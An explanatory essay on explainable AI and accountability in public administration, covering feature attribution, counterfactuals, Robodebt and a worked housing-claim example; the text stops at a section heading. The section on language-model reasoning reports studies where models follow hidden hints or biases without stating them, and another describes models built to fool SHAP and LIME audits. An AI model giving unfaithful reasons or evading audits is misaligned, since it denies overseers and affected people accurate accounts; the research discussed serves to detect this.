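# Explainable AI, domain expertise and accountability in the public sector

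## What accountability asks of a public decision, and what is in dispute

Public bodies use algorithms to sort benefit claims, assess asylum cases, rank fraud risks and flag reports of children in danger. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory in which US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Usually the system advises and an official decides. Many of these systems learned their rules from past data, and the people who work with them cannot read those rules directly. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that explain why a system produced an output. Governments have come to treat these explanations as a safeguard, because an official, auditor or citizen who can see the reasons should be able to catch mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether that works, or whether checking a decision also takes people who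 know the field.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital cleaner applies for housing support. A model scores her claim as ineligible, an officer confirms the score, and she receives a refusal with a computer-generated explanation. The explanation lists her March income as the factor that counted most against her, followed by her working hours and then the second adult at her address. These factors are accurate and did affect the score. But her March pay included wages the hospital had failed to pay in January and February, and the scheme's rules require the office to spread late wages over the months in which she earned them. Calculated that way, her income is below the limit.

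An officer with ten years' experience of housing claims might notice that the figure for March is more than any cleaner earns in a month, and ask about it. A newly hired officer would see only a high figure and a plausible reason. The cleaner knows about the late wages but has never heard of the rule, and the developers know the model but not the cleaner's circumstances.

### Accountability as a relation

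The word "accountability" is used so loosely that the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares it to a dustbin of good intentions. He defines it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without having the power to punish. He distinguishes accountability from transparency because an agency can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it.

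By this standard, the cleaner's letter provides information and the beginning of an explanation. It becomes part of an accountability relation once somebody, such as a tribunal, can question the housing office about it and change the result.

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) adopts this definition and examines how learned models affect each stage. Information suffers first. A deep neural network may connect inputs to outputs through millions of weights, so even its engineers cannot tell which parts of the data mattered. Vendors sometimes withhold much simpler models as trade secrets. There is also a gap in expertise, because technical specialists build the tools and public bodies give them to people who know sentencing or benefits but not modelling.

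Questioning gets harder because the forum has to ask about both the model's output and what the official did with it. The official may have deferred to the score, or followed it for some people and not for others. The output also depends on choices the designers made, such as which of several incompatible measures of fairness to satisfy. Busuioc regards these as political choices that seldom get a political debate.

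Judgment and consequences depend on the earlier stages of accountability, since a failure has to be diagnosed before anyone can correct it. Busuioc's example is a Wisconsin criminal case in which the trial judge referred at sentencing to a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The company did not disclose its method to the court or the defendant. The defendant received six years in prison, and the state's supreme court found no breach of due process. According to Busuioc, officials still have a duty to give reasons, and an agency that buys a tool it cannot understand is still accountable for the decisions it makes with that tool.

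### Explanations, models and people who know the field

In XAI, an explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. Often a separate method generates it afterwards for a model that people cannot read, and such post-hoc accounts vary in how faithfully they describe what the model did. An interpretable model needs no second method, because a person can follow it from input to output, as with a short points table. Busuioc wants public bodies to prefer such models, and cites research in which models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. That would make the housing office's system easier to question, but it would not by itself have helped the cleaner, because a readable points table that includes monthly income may still leave out late wages.

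Domain expertise is knowledge of the law, the facts and the people in a field of public work. Some of it is written down in statutes and manuals. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which practitioners gain from experience and cannot fully put into rules. For example, an experienced officer may sense that a payslip looks odd before she can say why. A human in the loop is a person who reviews or makes a decision before it takes effect. That person may or may not have domain expertise.

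### The case for explanations, and the argument against it

Outside overseers have rarely known as much as the agencies they oversee, and the best case for relying on explanations starts from this gap. According to Caputo, American administrative law dealt with it by making agencies keep records and give reasons, so that generalist judges could review a decision without matching the agency's expertise. As a result, courts often ended up checking the paper trail instead of the substance. Caputo thinks AI could make it possible to review the substance again by translating technical material, exposing hidden assumptions and answering citizens' questions with citations to the record. Benefit claims look especially suitable because the law sets out fairly determinate criteria for them in advance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) adds a mechanical test,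 in which a program turns statutory requirements into formal constraints and compares the agency's explanation with them.

In its strongest form, the claim is that when a decision applies written rules to recorded facts, an explanation that sets out the facts, the rule and the steps between them lets any careful reader check it. The reader does not need to have worked in housing benefits, for example. Caputo does not go quite so far, and would also require a dossier on each system and regular audits.

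The argument against has four premises:

1. To check whether a decision is correct, a person must compare it with the right answer.
2. An explanation describes how the system reached its output and does not supply the right answer.
3. The right answer comes from knowledge of the field.
4. Automation can destroy that knowledge, because people lose skills they no longer practise.

If all four hold, an office that dismisses its experts but keeps the explanations will be unable to check any of its decisions, even though it has a description of each one.

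Much of the support for the first three premises comes from *In Search of Verifiability*, by the computer scientists Fok and Weld (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps that person verify the AI's recommendation. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path far more quickly than they could solve the maze, and can see at once if it is wrong. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, they suggest that a path to one exit is not enough, because the reader would need the shortest path to each.

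Most explanations in the research literature list the inputs that carried the most weight, which does not show whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental comparisons. In five of them, people and AI together clearly outperformed both people alone and AI alone, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations in all five as allowing people to verify the answer. They made these classifications themselves after the results were published, so the pattern is suggestive but not a test.

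The maze is an exception to the second premise because a person can verify the answer from the explanation alone. Some public decisions are similar, such as a refusal for a missed deadline sent with the dated form. The cleaner's refusal is closer to the puzzle with three exits. If the letter included the income limit and her March pay, she could check the arithmetic. But the error is that the system never applied the rule on late wages, and she would notice that only if she knew the rule existed. A formal check against the statute could catch the error if someone had encoded the rule and the pay data marked which wages were late. Each condition requires a person who knows housing claims.

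The third premise holds even when the explanation exposes a mistake. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. That should alarm even a reader who has not made her own diagnosis. She does not always need to know the full right answer to notice a mistake, but here she does need to know where the lung ends. Interviews with UK public-sector staff in *Fault Lines* (2026) include a more ordinary example. A social worker had the AI assistant Copilot summarise an assessment, read the summary, and found that it described something completely different. The participant who recounted this thought the client might otherwise have missed out on the right care plan. This single recollection shows what catching such an error involves, but not how often staff do so.

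The first premise is harder to defend in some areas of policy, where the right answer may itself be in dispute. Diane Coyle's *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings, discusses the algorithm that assigned UK school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. It gave most weight to each school's past results, which held back strong pupils at weak schools, while small classes, common in private schools, were exempt from the adjustment. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation at each school and also to be fair to each pupil, but it could not do both. Neither an explanation nor an experienced examiner can resolve a conflict like that. The four premises apply best to decisions where law and fact settle the answer, or at least rule out most answers.

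As for the fourth premise, disuse is only one way to lose knowledge. Caputo observes that the US government is cutting its expert workforce while it is adopting AI.

### Four places for expertise

People who want experts to stay involved often ask for a "human in the loop", as participants in *Fault Lines* did. One participant said that AI should make no decisions affecting benefit payments or claims. The phrase usually means that a person is involved in individual cases, but experts could also contribute to system design, audits and appeals.

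These differences affect what happens to the cleaner's claim. A housing officer who helps with the design can prevent the error for every claimant by telling the developers about late wages before the model scores anybody, while an officer who reviews her case can prevent it only for her. Auditors who re-decide a sample of closed claims may find the pattern, but months later. An expert tribunal can correct the refusal if she appeals, but her refusal letter doesn't include anything to suggest that she should.

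Busuioc calls for domain experts to be involved in design, testing, monitoring and audit. Busuioc is wary of relying on reviews of individual cases, where a reviewer with no insight into the system can become a "hollow check".

### Whether officials need explanations at all

Views on explainability go well beyond the two sides of the numbered argument. Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. Busuioc would rather give up black-box models in high-stakes public work than try to explain them. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, thinks explainability may be necessary but is probably not enough without testing, independent audits and rules on liability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, shifts the requirement from the system to the decision.

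London argued in 2019 that doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works, and that choosing an explainable tool over a more accurate one harms patients. Krishnan added in 2020 that the distribution of outcomes can reveal discrimination without examining how the model works. Buijsman replies that if outcomes are what count, the relevant accuracy is that of the final decision, which a person using the system usually makes. In one experiment he cites, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without AI advice and 53.9% with it. The AI was right 86% of the time, but its advice did not help because participants mostly kept their own answer when the two disagreed. In another, professional recruiters performed worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

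Decision-makers therefore need explanations, in Buijsman's view, to judge when to rely on an output, to respond when someone contests the reasoning behind a decision, and to find out why a mistake happened. He concedes that the usual explanation methods have so far done little or nothing to improve reliance. He argues for better explanations than most of those now available, and in the meantime proposes that officials be able to explain the decision without reference to the AI. He gives the example of a health insurer whose system pays clear claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who decide without AI assistance, so a person makes every refusal.

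In the housing office, that would mean an officer decides the cleaner's claim without seeing a score. The outcome would then depend heavily on what the officer knows. An officer who has never come across the rule on late wages will still refuse the claim, and will be able to explain exactly why they refused it.

### The double-standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics ask more of machines than of people. People often rationalise their decisions after the fact. A loan officer may decide on a first impression of the applicant's clothes and then cite a more respectable reason. Officials typically explain an administrative decision in a few sentences about the decisive factor, and nobody demands an account of what went on in their brains. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable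 to deploy AI with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want it to require the kind of reasons people give one another. They fear that a stricter standard would keep out tools that make better decisions.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that AI should therefore be held to the same standard. He argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, whereas models vary with their data and goals, change quickly, and may discriminate in new ways. He offers little evidence that human opacity is so uniform, and part of his case concerns AI as a threat to human survival, which has little bearing on a benefits office. His point about unfamiliar errors does apply there, because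 supervisors have long experience with the mistakes of a tired officer but not with those of a model that has no field for late wages.

Bovens's definition suggests a further difference between an officer and a model. A tribunal can ask the officer why she passed over the payslip and hold her to her answer in the next similar claim. With a model, the tribunal has to find a person who will answer for the output.

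The objection is strong against anyone who insists on seeing a system's inner workings before it is used, but the four premises don't require that. If officials' stated reasons are as unreliable as Zerilli and colleagues believe, then a sensible-sounding reason from either a person or a program is weak evidence that the decision is correct, and somebody still has to check the payslip.

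## How explanations of algorithmic outputs are made, and when they are faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually did. A reason can sound sensible, and even be true of the person it concerns, but have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. How faithful an explanation is likely to be depends on how it was produced. A log of the rules that a program applied records the decision itself, while a list of influential factors usually comes from experiments that a second program ran on the model afterwards.

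### Rule traces and interpretable models

Some benefit systems apply rules that programmers wrote by hand, and can log each rule as they apply it to the recorded facts, producing a rule trace. If the housing office used such a program instead of a learned model, the trace for the hospital cleaner might list two adults in the household, the income limit for two adults, a March income above that limit, and a refusal. As long as the trace comes from the program that made the decision, it shows that the program took those steps with those values, but not that the programmers coded the law correctly.

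An interpretable model learns its readable rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) illustrates this with an invented law school that considers only applicants' undergraduate grades and admission test scores. One possible rule is to divide the test score by 100, halve the grade average, add the two and admit everyone above 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 175 and a grade average of 3.8 gets 3.65 and is admitted. The formula is itself the explanation, so the explanation is faithful by construction, and a rejected applicant can work out exactly what would have got her in. The formula shows how grades and test scores were combined, but not whether they were the right criteria.

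Readability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Some researchers count logistic regression as interpretable, for example, but it adds up factors on a log-odds scale that few housing officers would recognise.

### Dividing a score among its factors

Feature attribution is the usual post-hoc explanation for models whose workings people cannot follow directly. It gives each input a number for its influence on a single output. LIME and SHAP are the leading methods.

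LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a comparison of LIME with another method, used 5,000 altered copies per explanation. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation, but the sum is only a rough imitation of the model near this case. In Babic and Cohen's law school example, a neural network separates admissions from rejections along a curve. A straight line that fits the curve well for average applicants implies that someone with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

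SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Suppose a fraud model gives a claim with no warning signs a score of 0.10. An income mismatch, where the claimant's figure differs from the tax record, raises the score to 0.30 on its own, and a recent change of address alone raises it to 0.20. Together they raise it to 0.60. SHAP divides the rise from 0.10 to 0.60 between the two factors.

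The answer depends on which factor comes first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

- The mismatch adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.60). The average is 0.30.
- The change of address adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.20) and 0.30 if it comes second (from 0.30 to 0.60). The average is 0.20.

Together they make up the full rise of 0.50. These averages are Shapley values. For any number of factors, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give a general formula, which can be written:

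$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{S:\,i\notin S}|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of factors, S is any group of factors that leaves out factor i, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in S are present. The term in square brackets is the amount factor i adds to that group's score. The factorials, divided by n!, give the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two factors, each share is one half. With twelve factors there are 4,096 groups to score, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

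Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score and the starting point, which makes them look more definite than they are. On its own, a mismatch adds 0.20 and a change of address adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when a claim has both, and the Shapley method, not the model, splits it equally between them. An officer who reads "change of address: +0.20" might think that moving house adds 0.20 to anybody's score, but for a claimant without a mismatch it adds 0.10.

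### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the outcome, such as "had your income been below X, you would have qualified". A program searches for a case that is similar to the original, by some measure of closeness, but gets a different result from the model. Anyone with access to the model can test the explanation by entering the altered case, so a counterfactual is easier to verify than an attribution.

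However, a decision usually has more than one true counterfactual. Suppose the fraud office investigates every claim that scores 0.50 or more. Without the mismatch, the claim in the example would have scored 0.20, and without the change of address it would have scored 0.30. Either difference alone would have spared the claimant an investigation, so the office could truthfully tell her about one and never mention the other.

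### Why explanations of the same case disagree

The fraud score also shows how reasonable methods can divide the same number differently.

| Method | Income mismatch | Change of address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each factor to a claim with neither | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values, starting from a claim with neither | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Remove each factor from the claim with both | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
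| Shapley values, starting from a claim with a change of address | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The first three rows differ only in whether the 0.20 that the factors produce together is left out, split between them, or counted in full for both. *GRANITE* (2026) describes how methods treat such interactions as one of two main sources of disagreement between them. The other is how they treat correlated factors, such as working hours and income.

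The last row changes the baseline. Nobody can lack an income or an age, so SHAP has to fill in the "absent" factors with other values, usually from a reference group of other people. If the reference group consists of claimants who have also moved, SHAP attributes the whole difference to the mismatch and none of it to the move.

Methods disagree on real data too. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person in a standard income dataset with twelve inputs. SHAP gave a large weight to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5,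 where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The review argues that most of these disagreements are not contradictions, because methods with different baselines or different rules for absent factors calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that two methods share these settings before treating their results as conflicting. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, and disagreement can be useful. On German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that three methods showed similar patterns for the length and size of a loan but sometimes differed on whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, and it suggests that analysts examine those cases more closely. But a claimant gets one list of factors in a letter, usually with no indication of which quantity the method calculated.

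Using the same explanation method everywhere would not guarantee consistent explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP gave different attributions for different types of model, even when the models made the same predictions. If two vendors offered the housing office models that agreed on every claim, the reason given for a refusal could still depend on which model the office bought.

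### Explanations that the operator can steer

These choices matter most when the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. In an adversarial setting, the provider has an incentive to pick an explanation that is hard to contest, and can choose the method, its settings, the reference group and the detailed shape of the model. Because a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, nobody can show that the provider picked the wrong one. A public office can be in both settings, since it may work with its developers on a model and also have to defend a refusal before a tribunal.

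Later experiments show that a provider can change how important a factor appears just by grouping the data differently in the explanation. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on census records from Virginia to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important factor. When the researchers grouped ages into twelve bands for the explanation without changing the model, age fell to fifth place. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into a single category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero. In 98% of cases the weights still added up to the model's decision, so an auditor who used that as a test of faithfulness would have found almost nothing wrong.

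Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories for ordinary reasons, so an office could hide a factor this way without meaning to. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover these data choices as well as the model.

An operator can deliberately build a model that hides its discrimination from SHAP and LIME. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, some of which hardly occur in life, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The operator can design the model to detect these cases and give fair results for them, while it discriminates among real applicants. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested models of this kind in ten experiments. With one exception, SHAP and LIME identified the sensitive factor as the most important in at most 5% of cases. The paper's own method did identify it. A 2026 review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports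 a more general proof that an operator can make an unfair model look fair even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. These studies show that an explanation from a public agency could not rule out such deception, though none shows that an agency has done this.

### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen object even to post-hoc explanations that nobody has manipulated. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" and compare them to a parole judge's clerk. The judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's rulings, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. But the clerk has only found a pattern that fits the rulings, and a blue T-shirt would have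 fitted just as well if everyone who got parole had been wearing one.

LIME also fits a new formula for each person. In the law school example, the formula that explains one applicant's rejection would have admitted another applicant whom the school also rejected. If the two applicants compared their letters, they would realise that at least one letter did not describe the school's rule.

The main objection is that the law often requires a justification for a decision rather than its true motive. Babic and Cohen discuss the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's argument that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the facts, such as a low credit score, whether or not it drove the decision. Mathilde Cohen has argued similarly that a judge's ruling can be valid even if the stated reasons are not the ones that moved the judge. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who cites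 lack of remorse when giving Black defendants longer sentences, but never holds it against white defendants. Each stated reason is acceptable by itself, but the sentencing is still racist. They accept that courts cannot demand true motives from judges, who may not know them. But they argue that this does not excuse algorithms, because the actual grounds for a decision can be read from a readable model. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that people may not know their true motives, but conclude that nobody should ask more of machines.

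The comparison with the clerk somewhat understates what LIME and SHAP do. The clerk only studies past rulings, whereas these methods change the case and run the model again, as if the clerk could ask the judge to decide the same case with a different T-shirt. If the colour made no difference, LIME and some forms of SHAP would give it little or no weight. Other forms of SHAP can give weight to a factor the model ignores because it tends to accompany one the model uses. So an attribution can be decent evidence that a factor had some influence, but an office that presents it as "the reason" for a refusal is claiming too much.

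### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary prose, either before giving it, as a "chain of thought", or afterwards on request. The explanation is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. Researchers therefore test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the input and, if the answer changes, checking whether the stated reasons mention what was changed.

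In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate, used as a measure of faithfulness, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

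By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. The prompt asked the models to select an answer but not to justify it, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an agency that drafts its letters from the final answers would be using the less informative text.

The rates depend heavily on the test. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying Young's cases differently raises the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

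*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions closer to those made in the public sector. Seven models decided on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions, using pairs of files that differed in one attribute. An attribute counted as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions significantly but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models had an unstated bias in favour of women.

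Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said they belonged to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model mentioned religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. An official who read only one of the explanations would have seen a normal financial argument.

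The method has weaknesses. Another language model wrote the altered files and may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute, and the loan applications were synthetic. An unstated factor may also be legitimate. The program can test only attributes that a language model generates, though Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that domain experts could propose others.

The evidence is not all negative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

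$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, is a gain of 25%, because it removes a quarter of the errors. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that another model's explanation does not.

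But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, since an explanation can contain useful information about a decision and still leave out the applicant's religion. In a discrimination complaint, that omission matters more than the useful information.

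A model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). If so, the written steps of a long income calculation deserve more trust than the reasons given for a quick overall impression. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Prompting models with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to what people would point to, but also less faithful. An agency that asks for explanations that read well could therefore get less faithful ones.

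*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises some doubt about the tests themselves. It points out that asking for an explanation may alter the decision, and argues that existing measures of faithfulness do not suit explanations that models write about themselves. The models in the three main studies date from 2025 or early 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

### The case for models that need no second explanation

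In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, given the problems of post-hoc methods, people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. Besides the small models that Busuioc cites, Babic and Cohen report that a program called CORELS matched the accuracy of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida, with a list of three rules. Rudin argues that when many different models perform about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable.

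Her case is strongest for data in tables, such as incomes, dates and household sizes, which much of benefits work relies on. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, also cites research in which interpretable methods performed as well as black boxes on such data.

The case for readable models is weaker with images and free text, where a model may have millions of inputs that mean nothing individually. If claimants send in photographed payslips and handwritten letters, the office may need an opaque model just to read them, and a clear list of rules will then work from whatever that model extracted. Mathematically, the best readable model can also equal the best model of any kind but cannot beat it. In the invented law school, the straight line misclassifies 9 of 150 applicants and the neural network 6. Rudin answers that such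 a gap may only mean that nobody has found the right readable model yet. That may be true, but an agency has to choose among the models it has.

Babic and Cohen argue that agencies and companies should start with an interpretable model and move to an opaque one only if there is evidence that it suits the task better. They think a ban on opaque models may be wise in areas such as criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, even with some loss of accuracy, but they do not want a general legal requirement. Starting with an interpretable model also seems a sensible default for benefit claims, where a refused claimant has a right to know the grounds and the data are often simple.

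The argument that explanations cannot replace people who know the field does not depend on any of the failures above. Suppose the housing office adopts a short list of rules, and the cleaner's letter sets out exactly the rules and figures the program used. The explanation would be completely faithful, but her claim would still be refused.

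## Errors that a faithful explanation does not reveal

The error behind the cleaner's refusal occurred before the program calculated anything, because nobody had given it the rule on late wages. A faithful explanation can hide other errors besides such mistakes in turning the law into code. The input data may be wrong, the program may predict the wrong quantity, or the form may have no field for a decisive fact. Decisions that look reasonable individually may also form an unfair pattern. Different people are in a position to notice each kind of error, and they often don't receive the explanation.

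### A formula that anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme put an unlawful rule into code and applied it nationwide, without machine learning. The Department of Human Services, which administered social security benefits, used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the method. The department took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so.

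Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work for the other 13 and claims benefits. She reports everything correctly. Averaging her annual income of 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights assigns 1,000 dollars to each fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

In a simplified example, the benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. With no earnings, she was entitled to the full 600 and owes nothing. With earnings of 1,000, she would have been entitled to only 200, so the formula calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,200 dollars in all. The scheme could add a penalty of 10%.

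The formula's errors cancel out over the year, since it overstates her income by 1,000 dollars in 13 fortnights and understates it by the same amount in the other 13. But people claim benefits when they earn little, and those are the fortnights in which the formula overstates their income.

The formula was also unlawful, because entitlement under the Social Security Act depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. An official could have explained the automation to anybody in a minute. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called it "a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

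The cleaner's office should have spread her wages and did not, whereas the Australian program spread claimants' wages when the law required the actual figures. A reader cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which treatment is correct, but a social security lawyer can, and someone who knows the history of the policy might. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. Anyone familiar with those changes would have expected claimants' incomes to be uneven.

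### What people inside the government knew

Before Robodebt, the department's staff would probably have caught the error in this example. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Royal Commission's overview, which describes the older procedure. The department already compared its records with tax data, but a mismatch only triggered a review. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. An officer who did this would have learned about the 13 fortnights without work.

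Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Its designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and compliance officers had instructions to send people to the website. Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

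*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) reports that the department raised debts against 433,000 people, about 2% of Australian adults. The government eventually repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off claims worth 1.751 billion.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which Human Services had consulted, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Policy staff warned that debts calculated this way could be wrong. A paper for ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need a change in the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

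The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the Robodebt scheme complied with the law, and the scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, puts much of the blame on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

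Robodebt is evidence that employing experts is not enough. The government's lawyers understood the error, but their warning never reached Cabinet. The government also took the officers who knew how to check a payslip out of the process.

### Wrong records and missing facts

Robodebt also had plain data errors. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match an employer's name in two sets of records, it could count the same wages twice. A faithful explanation would then report the doubled figure as the person's income, because the program used that figure.

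The claimant is usually best placed to notice such an error, because she knows roughly what she earned. But she needs to see the figures for each employer and have proof of what she earned. The department was asking about wages from up to five years earlier, while its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. An experienced officer might also be suspicious of two identical amounts from employers with similar names.

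A missing fact is harder to find, because every recorded figure may be correct. Employers reported how much they had paid a worker over a period, which could be as long as the whole financial year, so the tax data did not show which fortnights the person had worked. Studying the explanation more closely would not have helped, since that information was in the employer's payroll records and the worker's memory.

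The same problem arises with learned models. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) examine a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. The number of appointments a person had missed was the third most important of the model's 315 inputs. Suppose a woman missed three because she was in hospital. An explanation would accurately list three missed appointments, and a stranger reading it would think her unreliable. She and perhaps her caseworker know the reason, but one of them has to realise that it matters and tell somebody who can act on it.

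### Predicting the wrong thing

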